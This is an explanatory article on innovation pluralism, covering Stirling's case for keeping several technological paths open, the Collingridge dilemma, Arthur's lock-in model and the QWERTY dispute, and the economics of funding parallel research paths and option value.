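# Innovation pluralism: governing new technologies by keeping several development paths open

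## What is innovation pluralism, and who proposed it?

Innovation pluralism is the view that a technology can develop in several directions, that nobody knows early on which is best, and that governance should therefore keep more than one open. Governance here includes anything that determines which lines of development get money, staff and permission, such as research budgets, regulation, public purchasing and patent law. Writers in this tradition use "path" or "pathway" to mean a course of development together with the institutions, skills and uses that grow around it. The petrol car is an example, because refineries, mechanics and suburbs grew up with it.

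Innovation pluralism is based on the observation that innovation has a direction as well as a speed. Much public argument ignores the direction. Politicians promise to forge ahead or warn of falling behind, as if technology could develop in only one way. Stirling, O'Donovan and Ayre pointed out in *Which way?* (2018) that governments and businesses routinely brand public objections to nuclear power or genetically modified (GM) crops as "anti-science". Yet someone who objects to GM crops may want more money for a different kind of plant breeding, so asking whether they are for or against technology reveals very little about their views.

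Andy Stirling is a professor of science and technology policy at the University of Sussex. In *Illuminating neglected uncertainties*, an essay on the study of research policy, he complains that people in the field treat productivity, excellence and pace as scalars when they are really vectors. A scalar, such as temperature, has only a size, while a vector, such as velocity, also has a direction. For example, two countries may spend the same amount on energy research but end up with different energy systems, one built around nuclear reactors and the other around wind and solar power. Their budget totals will not show this difference.

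"Innovation pluralism" is a loose label for a family of views with no founding text. Stirling's version is the best developed. He set it out as "pluralising progress", first in *Direction, Distribution and Diversity!* (2009), a working paper on sustainability and development, and then in *Pluralising progress* (2011), where he asked researchers to respect variety among their own disciplines as well as among the technologies they study. In *Towards innovation democracy?* (2014), the fully referenced version of a chapter in the annual report of the British government's chief scientific adviser, he turned the argument into advice for government. RadicalxChange's *Why I Am a Pluralist*, which calls for a "Plurality agenda for technology", comes from a different circle of writers.

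### The core claims

The argument has five steps. Most are factual, so they could turn out false for a given technology. The conclusion is a claim about what governments ought to do.

Innovation pluralism begins with the factual claim that many paths are feasible, which has to be tested separately in each field. Stirling's most detailed example is food. His 2014 paper points to "scuba rice", a variety that survives flooding. Breeders produced it by marker-assisted backcrossing, in which they cross plants and use genetic markers to select offspring, without transferring genes in the laboratory. Beyond crop genetics, he lists farmer-led breeding, seed sharing, intercropping, better storage and land reform. Some of these would compete with GM crops for research money, but storage and land reform would help whatever farmers planted, so counting them all as rival paths overstates the choice. On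 energy, Stirling goes further and argues that no definitive technical or economic reason rules out basing a zero-carbon system on nuclear power, carbon capture or renewables. He says one of the main obstacles to an all-renewable system is that authoritative policy figures deny it is feasible, which also shows that informed people rejected the claim at the time.

The claim that no society can follow every feasible path is also factual, and hardly anyone disputes it. Money and skilled people committed to one path are unavailable for others, and a leading path can become so hard to leave that better alternatives go unused, which economists call lock-in. The constraint is tighter for large projects than for small ones. A research council can fund a dozen small laboratory programmes at once, but a country will not build a dozen electricity grids. Stirling adds that declining to innovate is also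 a choice, with its own drawbacks and unknowns.

The next claim, that early leads reflect power as well as merit, carries most of the political weight. It is a factual claim about causes. An incumbent, in this literature, is an organisation or interest that gains from the path now in the lead, and Stirling gives a string of cases in which incumbents or the prospect of profit shaped the outcome:

- The fuel industry promoted lead as an additive for petrol over less profitable alcohol-based products, although the evidence that these were less harmful came very early.
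- Seed companies engineer crops to tolerate their own herbicides, which sells more herbicide, and an inserted gene can make a plant patentable.
- Drug companies have neglected new antimicrobials, which medicine badly needs, because they earn little.
- Military work is the largest single area of public research spending, in Britain and worldwide, while research on less violent ways to settle conflicts gets little.

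In *Mind the gap*, Lawrence and Montgomery (2026) make a similar case about artificial intelligence. They argue that public dialogues have produced clear demands for AI that improves shared wellbeing under democratic control, but that development has largely gone another way because the attention economy dominates the incentives.

This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. In an interview with the University of Stavanger (2026), Stirling called it entirely understandable that a pharmaceutical firm would pass over preventive care, however good, if it had no business model for it. The cases also don't show how much of any technology's lead comes from power. Profit partly reflects customer demand, and investors sometimes neglect an alternative because it works badly. It is hard to deny that factors other than merit help explain which paths are ahead. But showing that the leading path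 is usually worse than the neglected ones would require side-by-side comparisons, not just examples chosen to illustrate the point.

Stirling holds that experts and members of the public can reasonably disagree about which path is best, a claim that is partly factual and partly normative. On the factual side, he writes that expert rankings of the options overlap and may reverse under different but equally reasonable assumptions and values. He says that in over thirty years of work on policy appraisal he has never met a model whose conclusions did not depend on such choices. But calling the rival assumptions "equally reasonable" is a normative judgement about whose starting points deserve consideration.

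Stirling also draws on the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking can satisfy a short list of plausible conditions in every case. The proof gives no reason to keep an option that everybody ranks below another, because one of Arrow's conditions is that if everybody prefers one option to another, so does the group. Stirling accepts this limit when he denies that his position means "anything goes". He says good advice is "plural and conditional", meaning that several answers may be valid, each under conditions that the adviser should state. He calls this kind of appraisal "opening up" and appraisal that delivers a single recommendation "closing down".

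Stirling concludes from these premises that several paths deserve deliberate support. This conclusion is normative and does not follow from the facts alone. It also requires the premise that the benefits of variety outweigh the drawbacks of spreading effort thinly, or that the people who will live with a technology are entitled to a say in its direction, and Stirling believes both. The benefits he lists include a hedge against surprise, more learning, and a greater tolerance of failure, since an official who has backed several paths can admit that one of them failed.

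*Markets and new industrial policy*, a 2025 critique of industrial policy, shares much of his starting point but not his conclusion. It stresses how little any central authority can know, and infers that governments should not try to give the economy an overall direction. Its alternative, "polycentric evolutionism", lets arrangements between markets and states develop from many centres and at several scales. Someone who favours this scheme might also welcome variety. The disagreement is over whether anyone has to maintain that variety, which depends largely on the claim about power. If incumbents can deprive their rivals of resources, decentralised trial and error will not produce much variety by itself. If they mostly cannot, deliberate support adds expense for little gain.

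Stirling's pluralism is also narrower than "try everything". He concedes that diversity doesn't solve every problem and involves trade-offs, and he warns that powerful interests use "we must do everything" to win support for options they could not defend on their merits. A diverse portfolio may leave out a particular technology, and governments may phase out an entrenched one. He also grants that even the best path needs some closing down of options, through common standards and rules, before it can succeed.

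### Directing, direction and directionality

Ten years after the advice to government, Stirling returned to the word "direction". *Responsibility and the hidden politics of directionality* (2024) separates three meanings of the word that he thinks writers on innovation fail to distinguish.

*Directing* innovation means driving it towards a given end. A government that has settled on gene editing for its farms trains staff, builds public acceptance and removes obstacles, and the only open questions are how fast to go and at what risk. The *direction* of innovation means steering towards a chosen end, as when a government weighs gene editing against ecological farming and backs the latter. *Directionality* means recognising that many ends are possible and considering them together. Officials would compare gene editing, ecological farming and other options on equal terms, ask whose interests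 each serves, and perhaps support more than one. Stirling draws an analogy with physical motion, in which directing is overcoming inertia, direction is steering, and directionality is the whole space of possible movement.

Stirling complains that people keep reducing the wider idea to the narrower ones. The standard example is the policy "roadmap". A real road map shows many roads to many places, but he says a roadmap in innovation policy almost always shows only one. He gives no count, though the claim could be checked against government strategies. He sees the same narrowing when people speak of "the transition" or "the mission", as if there were only one. Plans to phase something out can also narrow the options. If climate policy concentrates on ending fossil fuels, with little attention to what should replace them, Stirling argues that established industries can promote nuclear power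 or carbon capture without a fair comparison with other options.

Other scholars accept that if every path has a direction, then so does the existing one, which makes it a mistake to call only new, green or mission-led policies "directional". In *The politics of directionality in innovation policy*, De Graaff, Wanzenböck and Frenken (2025) follow Stirling on this and treat every policy direction as the outcome of a political decision. But they divide the subject differently, distinguishing "giving direction", which identifiable actors do, from "systemic directionality", which emerges from the system as a whole as many choices add up over time. Stirling instead sorts cases by how many ends people have in view. The two schemes are compatible, and Stirling does not claim sharp boundaries between his three meanings, which he describes as having family resemblances.

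The 2024 paper places these ideas within a much larger thesis about "colonial modernity", Stirling's name for the global political order of the last few centuries, which in his account includes capitalism, state communism and fascism. His Stavanger interviewers suggested that such a broad frame might explain everything and therefore nothing. He answered that some 190 countries have signed up to "transform our world" without naming what they want to transform it from. The five core claims do not depend on this thesis, so a reader could reject it and still think that roadmaps should include more than one path.

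### Several routes or several goals

People who call for pluralism may be proposing either to keep several routes open to a goal that everybody accepts or to make room for several goals. Much confusion comes from treating these two proposals as one.

Zero-carbon energy could develop along several paths, and Stirling mentioned three to his interviewers: nuclear power, centralised renewables and distributed renewables. People who only want cheap power without emissions can regard these as competing bets. Once experience shows that some work better, the case for funding the others weakens, so this kind of pluralism may be temporary. It appeals to people of any politics who dislike relying on a single forecast.

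Plural goals are harder to deal with because better measurement does not settle which goal should take priority. In *A directional dilemma in climate innovation*, Mintz-Woo gives the example of carbon dioxide removal, which takes the gas out of the air. Two values, effectiveness and responsiveness to need, favor developing it in different ways. People who prioritize different values here may all want the technology, and they could agree on every fact about it and still disagree about how to develop it. Similarly, in the energy example, someone who values local control of electricity for its own sake will not give up distributed renewables just because a central plant turns out to be slightly cheaper.

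*A framework for mission-oriented innovation policy*, by Wanzenböck, Wesseling and colleagues, treats problems and solutions separately. Each can be "convergent" (well defined, with little dispute) or "divergent" (contested, complex and uncertain). Plural routes suit a convergent problem with divergent solutions. If people dispute the problem itself, funding five technologies towards one official target does not address the dispute, however varied the technologies are. The usual pluralist objection to "missions", policies that set a concrete public goal and direct innovation towards it, is that they allow any number of routes but their sponsors have normally fixed the goal. De Graaff and colleagues contrast missions with bottom-up experiment and participation.

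Stirling wants pluralism about both routes and goals. His question "which way?" can be about routes, while "who says?" and "why?" also concern goals. The case for plural routes rests mostly on uncertainty and can be debated in ordinary cost-benefit terms. The case for plural goals can't be proved or disproved by findings about costs, because it rests on a view of democracy, which Stirling understands as the capacity of the least powerful to challenge power. The same distinction applies to current arguments about AI policy. *Acceleration is not a strategy* (2026), by the British think tank IPPR, includes a guide to "directing AI to public value". In Stirling's terms, this is steering towards a chosen end, and it becomes pluralism about goals only if people with different ideas of public value all help define it.

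### Neighbouring terms

Innovation policy pluralism is a separate idea from American legal scholarship, despite the similar name. In *Innovation Policy Pluralism*, Hemel and Ouellette (2019) discuss the tools governments use to pay for new knowledge and distribute it. They split intellectual property into an incentive, the promise of a market reward to the producer, and an allocation rule, under which users get access only if they pay the owner's price. A government can then recombine these parts with other tools. "Matching" uses an intellectual-property tool for one part and a different kind of tool for the other. For example, a company could earn its patent reward on a drug while the state supplies the drug to patients free of charge. "Mixing" uses both kinds of tool for the same part, such as patents together with prizes, grants or tax preferences as incentives. "Layering" applies different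 policies at different levels, such as domestic public grants within an international patent system.

This is pluralism about instruments rather than technologies. A state could use all of these tools to push a single technology, or use grants alone to support ten. The choice of instruments can still affect which technologies get developed. Patents reward work that yields something a company can own, so a country that relies heavily on them will tend to get more patentable seeds and fewer improvements in crop rotation.

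"Openness" is more ambiguous because it has three meanings in these debates. It can mean freedom to innovate, so that newcomers can try something without asking permission. It can mean keeping future options available, so that society can change course as it learns more; Stirling's "opening up" serves this purpose. It can also mean public release, as when a developer publishes software or the trained parameters of an AI model for anyone to use. These three can conflict. Freedom to innovate may let one company grow so fast that it shuts out every alternative, leaving society with fewer options. Public release can also take several forms. Participants in the workshop behind *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) consistently rejected the idea that responsible openness means a single technological pathway, and described several configurations for different communities and purposes.

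Two rules for handling new technologies often come up alongside these terms. Precaution means acting on threats of serious or irreversible harm before the science is certain. Permissionless innovation means that the law allows new technologies by default and deals with harms as they appear.

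## Why do societies settle on one technological path?

Precaution and permissionless innovation apply at different points in a technology's life, and timing is a problem for both. Officials who act early have to guess at the technology's effects, while those who wait may no longer be able to change much. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

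### The Collingridge dilemma

While a technology is young, people can still control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they can see the harms, Collingridge wrote, "control has become costly and slow". A city council in 1900 could have planned its streets around trams at little expense, but it could not have foreseen the smog and traffic jams from cars. By 1970 the council knew about both, but by then the city had suburbs that nobody could reach without a car.

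Collingridge concluded that societies should prefer technologies whose mistakes are cheap to find and correct. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, trace his answer to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people can never be sure they are right and learn by finding their mistakes. Collingridge wanted a low "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy once a decision proves wrong. He also wanted technologies that tolerate error, so that a wrong choice, if discovered quickly, leaves people nearly as well off as the right one. Where nobody can estimate the control cost in advance, he advised choosing options with low fixed costs, because there is less to write off.

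In practice, flexibility favours many small units over a few large ones. Collingridge's warning signs of inflexibility were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in prefabricated tower blocks, nuclear power, big irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle. The trade-off is that large units may produce more cheaply once they work.

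He also described a trap he called the hedging circle. To be safe, energy planners forecast high growth in demand and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers then use more energy because supply is plentiful, which makes the forecast seem correct. Planners fear shortages more than surpluses, so building more large stations always looks safer than trying smaller generators or saving energy.

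Genus and Stirling find that writers on "responsible innovation", a movement to make research answer to society's needs, often cite Collingridge's dilemma but neglect much of his remedy. They value Collingridge for shifting attention from a technology's unknown future effects to qualities that people can examine now, such as flexibility and reversibility. But they also see gaps in his proposals. He wanted the groups affected by a technology to share power over it, each with a veto, but he did not explain how to identify them or give weak groups real influence. A veto would also protect whoever benefits from the existing path. And his preference for small steps fits badly with problems such as climate change that seem to need fast, large-scale action. Genus and Stirling reply that small steps can add up to radical change, but concede that "the tension still remains".

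### How a small lead becomes permanent

Collingridge said that mature technologies become "entrenched". The economist Brian Arthur built a simple model of how this can happen without anyone intending it. He circulated the model as a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and published it as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

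In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. People arrive one at a time in random order. Each picks the technology that is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it. Half lean towards A and half towards B. Arthur assumes increasing returns, which means that each adoption makes a technology more valuable to the next person, for instance because its makers learn from experience.

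Suppose the first group values technology A at 10 and technology B at 8, the second group values A at 8 and B at 10, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value. If *a* people have already chosen A and *b* have chosen B, a member of the second group gets 8 + *a* from A and 10 + *b* from B, and so prefers A once *a* − *b* is greater than 2. Likewise, members of the first group prefer B once B leads by more than 2.

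Until then each group follows its own taste, and the lead moves up or down by one with every arrival, like a running count of heads against tails. The lead eventually reaches 3 in one direction, after nine adopters on average. From then on everybody chooses the leading technology, so its lead can only grow. Even an observer who knew everyone's preferences could not predict the winner, because the result depends on who happened to arrive first.

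In this example, society does equally well with either technology because the two groups' tastes mirror each other. If the first group valued A at 14 instead of 10, A would be better overall, since the first group would gain 6 from having it and the second would lose only 2. B would still win three times in ten. The outcome can be worse when the technologies improve at different rates. In an example from Arthur's 1989 article, A is worth 10 to its first user and 20 after a hundred adoptions, while B starts at 4 and would reach 34. Everybody chooses A, although B would have matched A after thirty adoptions and then surpassed it.

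Late correction is also far more expensive than early correction in the model. In the original example, the payment needed to persuade an average newcomer to take B roughly equals A's lead. When A leads by 3, one payment of about 3 is enough to reopen the contest. When A leads by 100, a government would have to pay 98 newcomers in a row, at a total cost of about 5,000. But the government can hardly know whether B is worth rescuing when the payment is still small, because it has seen only a handful of adoptions. Arthur similarly concluded that small subsidies for a technology that has fallen behind do nothing, while large ones may drive out the leader instead of preserving both.

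Lock-in of this kind depends on returns that keep increasing. Arthur noted that if the improvements level off, two technologies can share a market indefinitely. Some technologies even become more expensive as they spread. Hydroelectric power does, because engineers use the best dam sites first. For this reason, Arthur expected most ways of generating electricity to share the market. This weakens the case that lock-in is everywhere in energy, the pluralists' favourite field, although one reactor design might still crowd out others within nuclear power.

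### The dispute over the evidence

The most famous alleged case of harmful lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) describes how Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop its metal typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs that did not jam in the same way were appearing. Teachers of touch typing, which was then new, adapted it to QWERTY.

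David gave three reasons why the layout then became permanent. First, typists' training had to match the layout of their machines. Second, as more typists learned QWERTY, QWERTY machines became more useful to employers, which gave new typists a reason to learn it too. Third, typists could not easily relearn their skill, whereas manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. He concluded that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system". His evidence included US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which suggested that retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival keyboard would pay for itself within ten days. David added that one story could not show how common such cases were.

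*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) re-examined the typing experiments and reported "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior. Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak himself had supervised the Navy study, and he had an interest in the result. Later research mostly supports the critics. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) describes a US government test of 20 typists, published in 1956, whose lead researcher advised against switching to Dvorak. *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited* (West, 1998) measured a 4 percent advantage for Dvorak when eight experienced typists typed common pairs of letters on both keyboards. Eight people typing letter pairs cannot settle the matter, but an advantage of that size would give few offices a reason to retrain their staff.

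Galbraith and Kay also challenge the idea that the layout was an accident. Neighbouring typebars on Sholes's machine jammed when they rose in quick succession, so he needed to separate letters that often occur together. Galbraith and Kay report that in a Mark Twain book of about 145,000 words, QWERTY would have brought neighbouring typebars together 146 times, and Dvorak's layout 2,358 times. QWERTY suited the machine Sholes designed it for. The early choice did persist for more than a century after that machine went out of use, though apparently with little harm.

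In a later survey, *Path Dependence* (1998), Liebowitz and Margolis separated three claims that are often confused. In the mildest, an early choice lasts but does no harm. In the second, people choose sensibly given what they know, but later regret a choice that has become expensive to reverse. In the strongest, people fail to take a better and affordable alternative that they could have known about. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two are common. In their view, only the third shows market failure, and they found no convincing case of it in private markets. They also reject another standard example, Britain's small coal wagons, citing research by the historian Van Vleck that found the wagons a sensible response to British conditions.

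They also argued that Arthur's model leaves out what people do to avoid bad outcomes. If somebody owns B, the owner can sell it cheaply at first and recover the money later. Arthur's own figures support this. The owner would need to give the first twenty adopters discounts totaling about 63 to make B as attractive as an unused A, and after a hundred adoptions B would be worth 14 more to each user than A. Buyers can also look ahead, as they did when they bought compact disc players before many discs were available.

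This reply is strongest when people can see that B has a better future, and pluralists assume that often nobody can. It also works better for patented seeds than for crop rotation, which has no owner to offer discounts. Liebowitz and Margolis suggest that users could agree among themselves to adopt an unowned technology, but this is easier for a few large firms than for millions of farmers.

The pluralist case for keeping alternatives as a hedge depends only on the second kind of lock-in, in which people make a reasonable choice, learn something new and cannot easily go back. The critics' evidence does count against the stronger claim that markets regularly pick technologies that were visibly worse at the time. David maintained in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* that the policy implications of his work were subtler than his critics supposed.

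### How incumbents make a path look inevitable

Liebowitz and Margolis limited their doubts about lock-in to markets. Where a state or an army controls the proceeds, they wrote, a bad arrangement may last a long time because nobody can simply buy out the people who gain from it. Stirling's political explanation of lock-in starts from this point, though he applies it to markets as well.

Arthur deliberately left power out of his model by assuming that both technologies were open to everyone and that nobody could manipulate the contest. In *How Deep Is Incumbency*, Stirling (2018) describes incumbency as a loop in which concentrated power sustains a path and the path sustains the power. He distinguishes this from mere persistence, which need not involve power. QWERTY looks like mere persistence, since David doubted Dvorak's suspicion that typewriter makers had conspired against his keyboard.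 Stirling's examples of incumbency include fossil fuels, private cars, tobacco and nuclear power. He argues that in such fields an alternative can be technically practicable, affordable and socially acceptable and still never get a chance.

Incumbents can bring this about by shaping expectations. David observed that a system could win merely because buyers expected it to, and Arthur found that rational expectations can make lock-in worse. In the earlier example, suppose people also count the users they expect to join later, and an official roadmap leads the second group to expect that A will end up with three more users than B. They compare 8 + 3 with 10 and choose A from the start. B loses its natural supporters, and the roadmap's forecast comes true.

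A policy roadmap that shows only one path can therefore help bring about the future it describes. Talk of a "race" can have a similar effect because it implies that there is only one path. Collingridge noticed that competing firms and countries often concentrate on perfecting the same technology and stop exploring others. Shared expectations can also be useful. When two options are equally good and everyone gains from a common standard, a roadmap that settles the choice early keeps people from investing in the option that loses out.

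Incumbents can also influence appraisal, the process by which governments and their advisers compare options. In *Responsibility and the hidden politics of directionality*, Stirling argues that researchers who want funding or influence tend to adopt the categories and measurements set by the leading interests. Officials who have spent heavily on a technology need to justify the decision and avoid blame for it. He also complains that favoured fields, such as machine learning and biotechnology, come to seem like ends in themselves. Genus and Stirling see the same habit in European Union innovation policy, which they say typically starts with a leading technology and looks for problems it might solve. Starting with the problem would force officials to compare solutions.

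### Telling power from merit

A technology's present performance is poor evidence of why it won. Arthur warned that under increasing returns, the winner is better partly because adoption brought it decades of investment that its rivals never had. A fair test would compare technologies at similar stages of development.

Arthur suggested looking for a "fossil record" of abandoned technologies that would have done as well as their rivals if developed equally. One of his candidates is the steam car, which lost its chance in North America between 1896 and 1898, when petrol models briefly took the lead. A NASA study in 1970 concluded that a steam engine for cars could weigh about as much as a conventional one and cost no more in fuel. But an engineering estimate cannot show whether drivers would have liked such a car, and Arthur advised caution about such claims.

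Comparing countries or groups of users can help show whether merit, chance or incumbents decided which technology won. If merit decides, the same technology should win wherever needs and prices are similar. If chance decides, winners should vary without much pattern. If incumbents decide, alternatives should do better where incumbents are weak or have lost their subsidies. In Liebowitz and Margolis's account, the contest between the Beta and VHS videotape formats points to merit. Beta had a two-year head start, yet home users moved quickly to VHS because its tapes ran longer. Professional broadcasters, who cared more about editing, settled on Beta.

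Archives can show whether funders dropped an alternative before or after anyone had tested it, and who chose the criteria, but it is easy to read too much into them. Galbraith and Kay went through about 600 letters and other documents from Sholes's circle and found only a few minor references to the keyboard layout. They take this as a sign that the partners were guarding a trade secret, though it is equally consistent with the partners thinking the layout unimportant.

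Stirling's theory that incumbents shape how technologies are appraised can lead to a similar mistake. A sceptic could dismiss any study that favours the leading technology as a product of incumbents' influence, and then no result could count against the theory. To avoid this, researchers would have to define a fair comparison in advance and accept the result. Stirling's 2018 paper is conceptual and leaves the testing to a planned companion study of British nuclear power. It does not establish his claim that most fields contain alternatives "clearly more generally desirable" than the dominant path.

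Of Stirling's cases, leaded petrol comes closest to supplying the missing evidence, because signs that its rivals were less harmful appeared so early. Genus and Stirling add that Kehoe was so dominant a scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s that his findings determined the official, and incorrect, limit for safe exposure.

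## When is it worth paying for several paths?

By the late 1950s, the US Air Force had to choose between competing weapon designs, and economists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, were working out how many development paths to fund. The right number depends on what success is worth, what each attempt costs, whether the attempts are likely to fail for the same reason, and how much delay matters.

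### Several attempts at one goal

Suppose a new kind of battery is worth 100 to a government. Each research path costs 10 and has a 30 percent chance of working, regardless of what happens on the others. A second success adds nothing. A single path is worth 30 − 10 = 20 on average. Two paths both fail 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent of the time, so at least one works 51 percent of the time, and the pair is worth 51 − 20 = 31. In general, *n* paths are worth 100 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ) − 10*n*. Three are worth 35.7, four 36.0 and five 33.2.

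Four paths are best, though barely better than three. An extra path helps only when all the others fail, so each one adds less than the one before. The second path adds 21 to the expected benefit, the fourth adds 10.3, and the fifth adds 7.2, which is less than it costs. Funding one path too many or too few makes little difference here, but a government that funds only one gives up almost half of the available gain. A more valuable battery would justify more paths. If it were worth 1,000, the government should fund ten.

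The economist Richard Nelson published the classic analysis of this question in 1961, using the example of a new fighter aircraft. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) gives the figures. Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Each prototype has a 40 percent chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. A poor design needs another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected total is $90 million and 58 months. With two, the air force can choose the better design, and the expected total falls to $88 million and 50.8 months. The second prototype more than pays for itself because it costs little compared with finishing a poor design. A third raises the expected cost to $90.8 million but saves about four more months, which Nelson thought worthwhile if the air force would pay $1 million to save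 a month.

Scherer objects that Nelson left out the cheaper plan of building one prototype and starting another only if the first disappoints. Trying up to three designs in turn has an expected cost of $80.4 million, less than any of the parallel plans, but takes 65.7 months. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three parallel prototypes are still the better choice, but if it costs less than about $500,000, trying the designs in turn is better. For the battery, trying the four paths one after another would yield 50.7 instead of 36.0, before counting any cost of delay, because the government would pay for only two and a half of them on average. Uncertainty alone therefore justifies trying several paths, but not trying them all at once.

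In Scherer's own calculations, a mixture of simultaneous and successive attempts does best. When each attempt had a 1 percent chance of success, as in the early search for new drugs, spreading the attempts over two rounds was much more profitable than making them all at once, while a third or fourth round added little. In another example, with a 5 percent chance per project, the cheapest schedule began with six projects and grew to 17 by the sixth round. This is the reverse of the usual advice to start with many options and narrow them. Starting small makes sense if the untried projects will still be available later. If early leads become permanent, as in Arthur's model of competing technologies, a government that starts with few paths may find the others closed when it needs them.

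In an earlier study for the Air Force, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) concluded that parallel paths make most sense when the technical advance is large, nobody is sure which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

Even very good experts can misjudge early on which development path is most promising. The American atomic bomb project initially backed five ways of producing bomb material, each expected to cost about $100 million, and carried four into production. Scherer notes that the apparent ranking of these methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 the centrifuge was one of the two favourites. Eleven months later officials cancelled its production plant because the method had proved intractable, but poorer countries later came to prefer it.

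### When paths fail together

The battery example assumed that one path's failure says nothing about the others. But suppose that all the paths rely on the same material, and there is an even chance that it will turn out to be unusable. If it is usable, each path works 60 percent of the time. Each still has a 30 percent chance overall, so anyone who assessed the paths one at a time would notice no difference. Their value as a group is much lower:

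| Number of paths | Net value if failures are independent | Net value if the paths share a weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 31 | 22 |
| 3 | 35.7 | 16.8 |
| 4 | 36.0 | 8.7 |
| 5 | 33.2 | −0.5 |

Funding two paths is now best, and the second adds only 2. The government's chance of success can't exceed 50 percent, however many paths it funds.

A weaker path can be a better second choice than a stronger one. A second path that uses the same material as the first raises the total from 20 to 22. A path that uses a different material, and so fails independently, would raise it slightly more, even with only an 18 percent chance of success. A committee that ranks proposals by individual merit and funds the top two would miss this. It would probably choose two similar proposals, because it would like both for the same reasons.

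Scherer similarly warns that his calculations assume independent attempts, whereas an organisation that runs several projects may favour one broad approach in all of them. This supports having several funders with different opinions. It also makes the number of projects a poor measure of diversity, so a funder has to judge how different the projects are as well, which is harder.

### What it is worth to decide later

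Another way to deal with uncertainty is to postpone an irreversible choice. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out what postponement is worth. Suppose a government is considering draining a wetland for farming. The project will gain 100 if the soil is good and the wetland does little to prevent floods, but lose 80 if the wetland protects a city downstream. The two outcomes are equally likely, and a survey will show in a year which one to expect.

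Draining the wetland now is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80 = 10 on average, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would approve the project. If the government waits, it will gain 100 half the time and call off the project the other half, so waiting is worth 50 minus the cost of the delay. Waiting is the better choice if the delay costs less than 40.

Arrow and Fisher called that 40 the "quasi-option value". In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) writes it as E[max(*X*, 0)] − max(E[*X*], 0), where *X* is the project's uncertain payoff and E is the average over what might happen. The first term is the average result of choosing after learning the truth, here 50. The second is the result of making the choice that looks best on average, here 10. The difference can't be negative, since a decision-maker can always ignore new information. It also doesn't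 depend on a dislike of risk, since the government in the example cares only about averages and still gains by waiting.

Economists who study business investment use a different measure, developed by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, which subtracts the cost of waiting. If the quasi-option value is 40, being able to postpone the project for a year is worth 25 when the delay costs 15, and nothing when it costs 45. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) shows that the two measures are not equivalent, although Fisher had argued that they were. Quasi-option value measures what the information is worth to someone who has already decided to wait, so a positive figure does not show that waiting is right. Arrow and Fisher wrote that an irreversible action may still be worth taking (quoted in *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann, 1985). Irreversibility reduces the action's benefits, and the decision-maker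 then weighs them against the costs as usual.

Waiting also has no value of this kind unless people learn something. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists the opportunity to learn as a third requirement alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. Less reliable information makes waiting less valuable. If the survey were right only 80 percent of the time, waiting would be worth 32 instead of 50, and the government should wait only if the delay cost less than 22.

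People often have to use a new technology to learn about it. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish learning that happens independently of a project from learning that requires the project. Biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants while the forest stands, but an oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil. When learning requires development, the chance to learn is a reason for some development, and how much depends on how large a trial has to be to be informative. Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning was more typical of environmental decisions. It seems less likely for a new type of reactor or crop, because people have to build or grow it to find out how it performs. They will usually learn more from a small trial they can stop than from pausing for a year.

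Making a project easier to reverse reduces the need to wait. If the government could restore the wetland and limit its loss to 20, draining it now would be worth 40, and waiting would be better only if the delay cost less than 10. When what Collingridge called the control cost is low, people can act early without risking a large loss if they turn out to be wrong.

Option value also helps to price a path held in reserve. If the leading technology has a one-in-five chance of disappointing, and a working alternative would then save society 60, keeping it available is worth 12. That might pay for a research team and a pilot plant, but not for building the alternative at the leader's scale. This spending is easy to leave out of a budget because it will look like waste four times out of five.

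### What variety costs

Splitting effort between technologies has drawbacks that the battery example leaves out. It reduces economies of scale, since two half-sized factories usually produce less cheaply than one large one. It also slows learning. If the cost of a product falls by 20 percent each time total output doubles, two technologies that share production equally will each be one doubling behind where a single technology would have been, and each will cost 25 percent more. Firms may also duplicate each other's work. Scherer simulated firms choosing projects at random from 100 possibilities. Out of 100 choices, about 36 repeated a project that had already been chosen, and these added nothing.

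But Scherer's simulation shows why some duplication may be worth accepting. Profits from innovations are uneven, and in the studies he cites, the top tenth of innovations earned between 48 and 93 percent of the total. When each project in his simulation cost $6,000, someone who knew all the payoffs in advance would have chosen 22 projects on average. For people choosing blindly, 50 throws gave the best result of the numbers he tried, because more throws gave them more chances to hit one of the few big winners. When each project cost $8,000, the best number fell to 20. Scherer cautions that such results are erratic because a few very large payoffs can change the averages.

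Variety also lets people combine technologies into something new, such as the hybrid car, which has both a petrol and an electric motor. In *Optimal diversity* (2008), the economist van den Bergh weighed this benefit against increasing returns to scale. The best policy in his model is an even split, an uneven split or complete specialisation, depending on the conditions. He criticised the usual theories of option value for assuming the benefits of diversity without explaining how they arise.

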